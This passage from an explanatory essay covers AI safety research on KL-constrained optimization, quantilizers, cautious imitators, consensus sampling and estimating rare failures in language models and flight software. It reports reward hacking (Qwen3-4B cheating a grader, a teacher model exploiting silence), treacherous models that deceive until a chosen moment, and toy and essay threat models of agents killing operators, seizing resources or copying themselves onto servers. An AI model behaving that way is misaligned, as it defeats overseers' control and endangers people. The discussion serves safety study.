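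The proof relies on each time step being a new event and on some very large numbers having short descriptions. After a million steps of data, the next power of ten is 10^7, and after a trillion steps it is 10^13. Writing 13 instead of 7 takes about one more bit, so a million times as much data raises the KL bound by less than one nat.

This part of the argument is weaker in practice than it sounds, because step 10^13 may come long after the system has been retired. Ordinary surprises are more worrying, such as the unprecedented road conditions that Cohen and colleagues note self-driving car developers still encounter despite their enormous datasets.

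Real imitators are neural networks, which may err in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts in simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted an action and how much that action would vary. The predicted variation fell to almost zero away from the demonstrations, so the network was most certain in situations unlike those it was trained on. A KL penalty then pulls the system strongly towards the network's guess, even if the guess is poor.

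Rudner and colleagues got better results with a statistical model that becomes more uncertain farther from its data. But Cohen and colleagues worry about this kind of imitator, because staying close to it restricts an optimizer least in unfamiliar situations. Staying close to an overconfident network is more restrictive, but if the network's guess is a catastrophic action, then p, the base's probability of catastrophe, is close to 1.

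### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The system played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies was. Mixtral was also the teacher's base distribution, and the total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

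With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Continued silence then used little more, because Mixtral itself gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to force silence every time, but it used nearly all of it trying and had moderate success.

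GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified model the better teacher in 88.7 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 84.7 percent of those with the 10-nat version. It rated the 10-nat version better than the 20-nat one in 82.3 percent of comparisons. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, the KL divergence per token halved. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

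Cohen and colleagues use the budget to argue that the imitator falls silent more often than real people do. If the system always shows a behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the imitator, the imitator must show that behaviour with a probability of at least 1 in e^10, or about 1 in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the system was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose conversations Mixtral had learned from.

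The 10-nat teacher wasn't always silent, so the figure of 22,000 doesn't follow from its average KL divergence alone. A system that falls silent in half its conversations can keep that average at 10 nats even if the imitator falls silent only once in 2 billion. But the experiment's limit was stricter. After each token, the program subtracted the logarithm of that token's actual probability ratio from the remaining budget. Apart from some overshoot when an unlikely token came up, this worked like a ratio cap of 22,000 on the whole conversation. If half the conversations were silent, the imitator's own rate was then at least about 1 in 44,000. It is reasonable to guess that real teachers fall silent less often than that, but nobody counted.

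The failure was also harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. The experiment does show an optimizer finding a simple pattern that its base rarely produces, then staying with it with little further divergence from the base.

A tighter constraint can prevent this kind of exploitation, but it may also prevent most of the improvement. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Without a KL penalty, the model cheated 49.8 percent of the time under one prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

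### What a ratio cap changes

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem in terms of KL divergence, but step 4 of their proof shows that the reckless policy's probabilities are at most 2^Δ times the imitator's. A cap of 2^Δ or more on this ratio therefore allows the system to adopt the reckless policy completely.

A smaller cap allows the reckless behaviour only some of the time, and in that case the two constraints differ greatly. The table assumes that this behaviour has probability exactly 2^−Δ under the imitator once E has happened. The theorem gives this value as a minimum, so the true probability could be higher.

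| Extra instructions, Δ | Probability under the imitator | Highest probability with a KL budget of 10 nats | Highest probability with a ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 1 in 33,000 | 97 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 51 percent | 1 in 11 million |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 15 percent | 1 in 10^28 |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10^301 | 1.5 percent | 1 in 10^299 |

Nobody has calculated Δ for a real system. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part as small, with just enough code for a search, a rule for updating probabilities and a few conditions. That code would still take hundreds of bits or more in an ordinary programming language. If Δ is that large, a ratio cap of 100 makes this particular danger negligible, while a KL budget of 10 nats allows the reckless behaviour in at least one use in a hundred or so. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to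 KL budgets and a much weaker one to ratio caps.

Even with a ratio cap, the imitator's base rate of catastrophe can be higher than the people's. With Δ at 30 bits and a cap of 100, a million uses after E could bring the total probability of catastrophe to about 9 percent, even if the people would never have caused one. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on the imitator's own rate. Neither decades of safe human work nor trials of the imitator in familiar situations provide one, because the extra probability appears only after E.

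One can accept all this and still think the imitator is safe when nobody optimizes on top of it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments to the contrary. An imitator that does something terrible in one in a billion unprecedented situations may be quite safe until an optimizer seeks out that situation.

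### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It uses a list of possible models of the people, and a setting, α, determines how unlikely a model must be before the imitator ignores it.

1. Weight the models by how well they have predicted the people's actions so far, and rank them.
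2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, use the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, ask the people to choose the action.

In one example, a travel agent sends restaurant requests for three fussy clients. After 1,000 steps, the remaining models give one request probabilities between 11 and 44 percent, while the agent's true probability is 22 percent. The imitator makes the request itself only 11 percent of the time and adds the other 11 percentage points to its probability of asking the agent.

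If the true model of the people is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. A ratio cap gives a better result by the same reasoning. The constrained policy's probabilities are at most C times the imitator's, and so at most C times the people's. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most C × p, where p is the people's own base rate, and the system never does anything the people never do.

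The probability that the true model stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. The full limit is therefore C × p + α/w. The second term applies once over the system's whole lifetime, not to each use. If w is one in a million and the designer wants α/w to be at most one in a million, α must be at most one in a trillion.

This limit assumes that the system stops for good when it declines to act, and that stopping is safe, which may not be true half-way through an operation. If people instead choose one action and the system then carries on, an action can become more likely than if people had acted throughout. Without any optimizer, its probability can grow at each step by a factor of up to 1 plus the probability that the system asks people to choose, and these factors multiply across steps.

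Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit for that case too, and it falls towards zero as the people's own rate does. But the limit is extremely loose. With the settings of the travel example, it is below 100 percent only if the people's own rate is less than one divided by a number with more than 10^19 digits.

The imitator did far better in the example, where it had 531,441 possible models of the agent and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in about 4 percent of the steps when a client wanted a restaurant. No client quit. The possible models included the true one by design, as the theorems require, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a model of a real person will never be exactly right.

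#### How many questions it would ask

The imitator asks less and less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but their bound on that sum grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. The researcher Paul Christiano questioned this growth in the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 forum post presenting the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

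Christiano's example has N models of a person, of which one is right, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. The decisions all look alike to the imitator, so it has to ask the person every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a detailed model of a person w could be smaller than 2^(−10^14).

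Cohen agreed about the example but considered it unrealistic. He argued that each early observation should eliminate a large share of the wrong models, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The number of further questions would depend on how much weight the true model has compared with treacherous models, which predict people correctly until a chosen moment and then predict something harmful. Cohen guessed that the true model would be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

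Christiano wasn't convinced. He wrote that if the models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the true one took 100 more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one. The ratio of their weights would then be 2^100, or about 10^30, which is more questions than anyone can answer.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks fewer questions in the simple case where people always act predictably and choose between two actions. The system asks only when the models predicting one action don't clearly outweigh those predicting the other. Christiano agreed that this resolved how many questions the system needs to ask in that case, but the number still depends on the same ratio.

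Nobody knows this ratio, so the resources required could be anywhere from modest to impossible to supply. Christiano's example also shows why the imitator can't ignore unlikely models. Each wrong model is right on almost every decision, but the one it gets wrong may cause the catastrophe.

The remedy also limits what the system can achieve. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Cohen and colleagues' plan stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another pointed out that people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if finding it took steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and expect their method to allow decent superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

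### Versions that can run

Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build this imitator and could not test it. The closest practical method is consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It replaces the list of every plausible model with a handful of real models. At least s of these must be safe, but nobody needs to know which.

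The system picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates the probability of that output under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer.

In each round, the probability of returning a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which is never more than the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the probability of returning it is at most R times the safe models' average, so R is a ratio cap. Suppose two safe models each write a piece of malicious code once in a million uses, and a sabotaged third model writes it half the time. With s = 2 and R = 20, the system returns the code at most once in 50,000 uses.

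The drawback is again that the system sometimes refuses to act. Suppose the two safe models overlap by 20 percent, meaning that the smaller of their probabilities for each output adds up to 0.2 over all outputs. The system then gives no answer at most 12 percent of the time with R = 20 and at most 0.5 percent with R = 50. But Kalai and colleagues warn that ordinary language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer.

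In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues criticize the method for depending on frequent refusals, and report that it becomes highly vulnerable when someone deliberately manipulates the unsafe models. In their alternative, a system that has rejected R outputs tosses a coin to decide whether to give no answer or return one of the rejected outputs. This makes the system more useful, but the simple proof of the cap relies on the acceptance test, so it doesn't cover outputs that failed the test.

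Consensus sampling also leaves the original gap open. Its guarantee is relative to the safest models in the group, whereas the imitator that asks for help has a guarantee relative to the people it imitates. Models that learned from the same text may all give a little probability to the same simple behaviour in a new situation, and then no model's probability is low enough to block it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

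## Random or uninformed behaviour as the base

A system that imitates people learns some of their competence, and most catastrophes require competence. A designer could instead use random behaviour, which has none, as the base. A robot that moves its joints at random may fall over, but it won't build a weapon. The designer also knows the exact probabilities of random behaviour, so the base has none of the error that comes from learning to copy a trusted policy.

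Random behaviour isn't safe everywhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that an agent pressing random controls in the building game Minecraft would hardly change the world, but that random actions could be very harmful in other environments. Turning valves at random in a chemical plant would be an example. The designer therefore has to argue, for each setting, that the base rate of catastrophe is low.

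### Why competence can be worse than chance

In March 2026, the same three researchers gave conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe but a capable system with a flawed goal causes a catastrophe. They compare two ways of acting without knowing what people want.

- An uninformed policy is a way of behaving that the designer picks without learning anything about the actual environment or spelling out any preferences. The best uninformed policies are those that do best on average over all the possibilities the designer considers.
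- An uninformed reward is a goal that contains no information about people's preferences. A fully capable agent then pursues it.

An uninformed policy mostly leaves the world as it is, and people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. A capable agent with an uninformed goal rearranges the world. The safety threshold lies between the average true values of these two kinds of behaviour, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

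Their main theorem concerns a proxy that the designer fixes in advance and a capable agent then maximizes. To keep the agent above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true goal:

KL(threshold‖value of an uninformed goal) / a

The KL divergence here is between two coins, one whose chance of heads is the threshold and one whose chance of heads is the value of an uninformed goal. Each outcome has an average chance, over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the largest of these averages.

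Suppose the best possible value is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an uninformed goal is worth a millionth, including an allowance for how much its value varies. The KL divergence is then about 9 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. It needs so many because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable. The agent will pick the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, so the proxy has to be right about a vast number of outcomes, most of which never come up.

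By one estimate, a coding agent's goal might require millions or billions of terabytes. This seems too high because the estimate is based on the terabytes it might take to describe one complete future. The theorem requires only enough bits to pick out some safe future, which is about 20 bits if one future in a million is safe.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of another. Real preferences are more regular, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. The researchers extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that *a* can stay tiny if the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of a safe group, *a* would be close to 1 and the requirement in the example would fall to about 9 bits. The theorem is a good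 reason to worry about fixed goals in unpredictable environments, but it doesn't establish that every such goal is hopeless.

#### Catastrophe as an average

Marklund and colleagues have since proposed a definition of catastrophe based on two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a Minecraft world whose blocks change at random. Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. This definition doesn't depend on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

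In the paper's small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

This definition is based on expected performance, so it can miss the risk that the reply is meant to limit. Suppose a policy in that grid world has a 1 percent chance of reducing the value to 0 and otherwise raises it to 8.5. Its average is about 8.4, which is above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic by this definition. If the people responsible had instead defined catastrophe as a value of 0, the policy would have a 1 percent chance of causing one.

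### Limiting capability by the right amount

The March work also includes a positive result called Goldilocks' Law. The base distribution chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and the system optimizes the proxy under a KL penalty. The researchers prove that a suitable proxy and penalty weight make the system better than the base, even if the proxy contains almost no information about the true goal. The only other condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might be better than others.

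Suppose the base chooses equally between two policies with true values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy is the true value plus random error. The better policy gets the higher proxy score more often than the worse one does, so a slight shift towards the higher score raises the average true value above 0.5. The proof applies this argument to any finite set of policies. But the proxy's errors have to be unrelated to the true values. If the proxy systematically gave the worse policy the higher score, even a slight shift would do harm.

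If the system reaches the exact optimum, this way of limiting capability imposes a ratio cap of e^(R/λ), as with language models, where R is the range of the proxy scores and λ is the penalty weight. The cap covers everything the system does in one use, because the system draws a complete policy once instead of adjusting every action.

However, the proxy in their proof has errors with no fixed limit, so the designer can't know R in advance without clipping the scores. Their guarantee also concerns average value. It shows that some amount of optimization helps, but not how much is safe or how large the benefit will be.

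### The price of an incompetent base

Here s is the probability that the base succeeds at a task, not the share of catastrophes it stood for in the discussion of quantilizers. With a ratio cap of C, the constrained policy succeeds with probability at most C × s, because the cap applies to successes as well as catastrophes. A system that must succeed nearly every time therefore needs a cap of about 1/s, and the limit on the probability of catastrophe becomes p/s.

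A very low base rate of catastrophe doesn't help if success is even rarer. The table compares two incompetent bases with a group of skilled people. In the last column, the tolerated probability of catastrophe is 1 percent.

| Base | Success rate s | Base rate of catastrophe p | Cap needed | Limit per use, p/s | Uses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incompetent base | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
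| Second incompetent base | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Skilled people | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 5 million | 50,000 |

The second incompetent base causes catastrophes ten times as often as the first, but its limit on the probability of catastrophe is 10,000 times higher. The skilled people cause catastrophes a hundred times as often as the first base, yet their limit is one-fifth of the first base's because they usually succeed.

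Accepting more failures doesn't avoid the added risk. Someone could leave the base unchanged and run it until it succeeds. If each attempt has probability s of success and probability p of catastrophe, this takes 1/s attempts on average, so the expected number of catastrophes per success is again p/s.

For truly random behaviour, s is usually too small to give a useful limit. On a keyboard with 30 keys, random typing produces a particular 20-character program about once in 3.5 × 10^29 attempts. About once in 660 billion attempts, it begins with a particular eight-character command, such as one that erases a disk. That base rate would be low enough for most purposes, but p/s is about 5 × 10^17, which gives no limit because a probability can never exceed 1.

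The true risk can be far lower than p/s. If a system always succeeds under a cap of exactly 1/s, it has to take each successful action as often as the cap allows, so it behaves as the base does when the base succeeds. Its probability of catastrophe is the share of the base's successes that are also catastrophes. If the 20-character program is harmless, that share is zero, no matter how often random typing erases disks.

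### Does more power always mean more danger?

Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the same extent that it is more powerful. A model that imitates one good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Both behaviours are rare under the base distribution, and selecting harder makes rare behaviour more common.

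This is right about the worst case for a single use, but the extra power can still be worth the added risk. Suppose the base succeeds 5 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 can succeed every time, with a probability of catastrophe of at most one in 50 million. Running the base until it succeeds takes 20 attempts on average and carries the same risk. The quantilizer is therefore up to 20 times as dangerous per use but no more dangerous per success. A commenter on Jermyn's post similarly said that quantilizers are meant for cases where the base is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering.

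Jermyn's argument is much stronger for tasks that the base almost never achieves. Another commenter suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its ordinary good work gradually improves and it never has to imitate an extraordinary expert. Jermyn replied that a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous model. The arithmetic supports him, because training the model in each round to copy the best 10 percent of the previous round's outputs can make an output a million times as likely after six rounds as it was at the start.

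#### A quantilizer as an optimizer with little output

Some critics argue that when the base consists of random strategies written in a language that can express computer programs, a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer that may output only a few bits.

1. A strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up at least about 1 in 2^n of all random strategies, give or take a constant factor. A quantilizer with q a little below 1/2^n therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
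2. A short program can generate a long list of random strategies. One of the first 2^n or so will probably be in the top 1/2^n, and stating its place in the list takes about n bits. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits of output can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

By this argument, a ratio cap of 1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits of output and a cap of a million to about 20. The critics regard quantilizers as a failure because, they say, researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and weren't satisfied with it.

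But the argument shows only that the two systems can achieve similar scores. How dangerous they are depends on what the bits select. If the bits encode a program, a dangerous strategy with a short description is easy to specify. It is also fairly common among random strategies, so the cap that the task requires may be large enough to allow it. If the bits instead select among drafts by trusted people, two bits can select only one of four drafts. The probability of catastrophe is then at most 4 × p, even if a superintelligence chooses the bits, as long as it can't affect the world in any other way. The equivalence is therefore an argument for quantilizers when the base is safe.

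#### When successful plans are dangerous

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. The essay argues that if all we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a way to run a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed, then carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Success at something so hard usually requires capabilities that are dangerous in other ways, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also seizes resources and removes anyone who might interfere.

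Nearly all of the base's successes would also be catastrophes. A cap of 1/s would then be harmful, because a system that always succeeded under it would have to reproduce those successes and so would nearly always cause a catastrophe. A looser cap would let the system choose the few safe plans, but only if its proxy distinguished them from the catastrophic ones.

Nobody has sampled such plans, so the claim rests on reasoning about what hard tasks require, and the true share of successful plans that kill everyone could be much lower. Random plans would still be too dangerous to use as a base, because even if only one successful plan in a thousand killed everyone, each use would have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so.

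Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, made a toy model of the problem in *The murderous shortcut* (2024). To build a tower, an agent has to place a brick on each of N consecutive steps while a human operator watches. At each step, it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10^−20, it kills the operator and places a normal brick. Kwa then looks only at the runs in which the agent completes the tower, as a quantilizer that always succeeds would.

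In one version of the game, either kind of brick can be used. Killing the operator hardly helps, so it would take about 3.5 × 10^19 bricks before half of the completed towers involved a killing.

In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. While the operator is alive, only normal bricks work, so each step succeeds a quarter of the time. After the operator is killed, either kind works, and each step succeeds half the time. An early killing doubles the chance of success at every remaining step. The odds that a completed tower involved a killing are 4 × 10^−20 × (2^N − 1), which gives a probability of about 60 percent for 65 bricks and 99.9 percent for 75. To make a killing unlikely in a completed tower of 1,000 bricks, the probability of one at each step would have to be below about 1 in 10^301.

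Kwa describes the model as mostly interesting rather than directly concerning, because it leaves out human oversight and how a real system chooses its plans. But he expects real actions that increase an agent's power to work similarly, such as an AI system copying itself onto a thousand servers, which would let it do more at every later step.

Jermyn's argument fits the game with the clumsy operator, where safe successes become rare much faster than ones in which the operator is killed. It is misleading for the other game, in which nearly every success is safe. But a designer who knew only p and s couldn't tell that the other game was safe. In that game with 65 bricks, the base kills the operator in about 6.5 × 10^−19 of runs and completes the tower in 2.7 × 10^−20 of them, so p/s is about 24, which is above 1 and gives no limit. The actual probability of a killing in a completed tower is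 about one in 10^18. To rely on that figure, the designer would have to know how the base succeeds as well as how often.

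## Measuring rare failures in language models and aircraft software

A designer can choose the ratio cap but has to find out the base rate. Most of the examples so far assumed a rate, such as one in a million or one in a billion. Aircraft engineers also need failure rates this low, and in the early 1990s two pairs of researchers worked out whether testing could confirm them.

The best-known requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

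### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every ten billion hours on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure: about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten at once, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

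A long test without any failures is also evidence, but by the 3/N rule it would have to last about three times as long. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after such a test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion-hour test. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. If the goal is an even chance of a million hours without failure and the test lasts only 1,000 hours, the observer must more or less believe from the start that the program meets the goal.

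Engineers usually repair a program as they test it, so they could try to project its improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cuts the failure rate roughly fourfold. A program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10^15 per input, which would take 23 repairs on this trend. Testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug. For five other programs, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

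The waits are so long because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

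Testing can't show that the versions fail independently at the level that matters, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the voting system would fail about once in three billion hours. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably miss them. The same problem arises when relying on several language models not to fail together.

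### What engineers rely on instead

The certification rules for airliner software set no numerical limit on the probability of errors, because their drafters concluded that nobody could estimate it with enough confidence. The rules rely instead on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that this gives far less assurance than the original requirement calls for. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 does highly recommend statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

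A developer's good record adds only limited confidence in its next program. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has about an 8 percent chance of missing its target.

Engineers can also design a system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs a failure rate of one in a billion, engineers could add a separate shutdown mechanism that fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are independent. Designers of an AI system could likewise deploy it only where a catastrophe would also require another safeguard to fail.

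Engineers also commonly change trusted designs in small steps, which resembles holding an AI system close to a base distribution. Littlewood and Strigini consider this sensible, but they note that reinforcing one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that can't bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make the program worse as to improve it.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that with such tests, the main doubts are about the test itself, such as whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also reject the fixed limits on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them, because this depends on the system,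 the evidence and the money available for testing. They add that good design practice supports a different claim, that a program has no faults at all, which rests on reasoning and not on a count of failures.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Language models are easier to test than flight-control software in one respect. The testing times above are long partly because a flight controller handles ten inputs every second, and each is a chance to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with only one input an hour, and a testing time of a tenth of a second per input, would need about 32 years of testing instead of a million years. A developer running a thousand copies of a model could do this testing in under two weeks, though someone would also have to judge all the answers.

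Developers need to run models many times, because a model that looks safe on one try may not be. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next token, it complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

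That experiment took more than 15 million answers, so they developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. It has three steps.

1. Make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, but otherwise stays as close to the original as possible.
2. Draw answers from the copy and have a judge, here another language model, mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Add up these weights and divide by the number of answers drawn.

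Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it half the time. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original's true rate. If we drew 500 answers from the original instead, we would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer. Prinster and colleagues used the same kind of weights to judge a new policy from a safe policy's past cases.

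Angell and colleagues report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. They checked it against the 10,000 direct answers per request, and most of the estimates agreed well. But this check is weak for the rarest failures. If one of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. The method sometimes gives much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which 10,000 direct answers can't confirm.

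The method also assumes that the altered copy fails in all the ways the original does. Suppose the original has two kinds of failure, each with a rate of one in 20,000, and the copy makes only one of them common. With 500 draws, the estimate will probably be about one in 20,000, half the true total, and nothing in the data will show that the other kind is missing. This matters especially for catastrophes, because designers may not know all the ways one could happen. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge doesn't recognize.

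#### The effect of rewording a request

The estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For the request with the rate of 5 in a trillion, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate to 1.5 in 1,000. For another request, the unmodified base model's rate rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A designer who had measured only the original wording and applied a cap of 100 would have put that second risk at one in 10,000.

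*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics questions. Out of a vast number of possible versions of a problem, a small set consistently caused far more errors than the rest. The paper applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. Its method identifies the error-prone versions, samples them more often, and corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

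### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Rare events often follow a series of less rare ones, and splitting methods use this to estimate how often the rare event happens. If one run in ten passes the first level of some score, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six levels, then one run in a million passes all six. Each step is common enough to measure with a modest number of runs, and multiplying the measured fractions gives the rate of the rare event.

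Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to measure how often models write excessively long answers. Their method needs only a model's prompts and answers, so it works on commercial systems. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would answer a randomly generated prompt with at least 6,000 tokens.

The first level used 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers exceeded 492 tokens. The program then made small random changes to the prompts that had produced those answers, and kept only new prompts whose answers also exceeded 492 tokens. The longest tenth of these answers exceeded 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth at the next level exceeded 2,243. At the last level, about 23 percent reached 6,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 6,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 ×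 0.1 × 0.23, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 answers. Direct sampling with the same number would probably have found one such answer or none.

In four configurations where direct sampling was also practical, the average estimates fell within its margin of error. The researchers don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they stress that the rates apply only to their artificial prompts. The random prompts came from the vocabulary of a small model, and choosing a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 60.

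#### Reaching one in a billion

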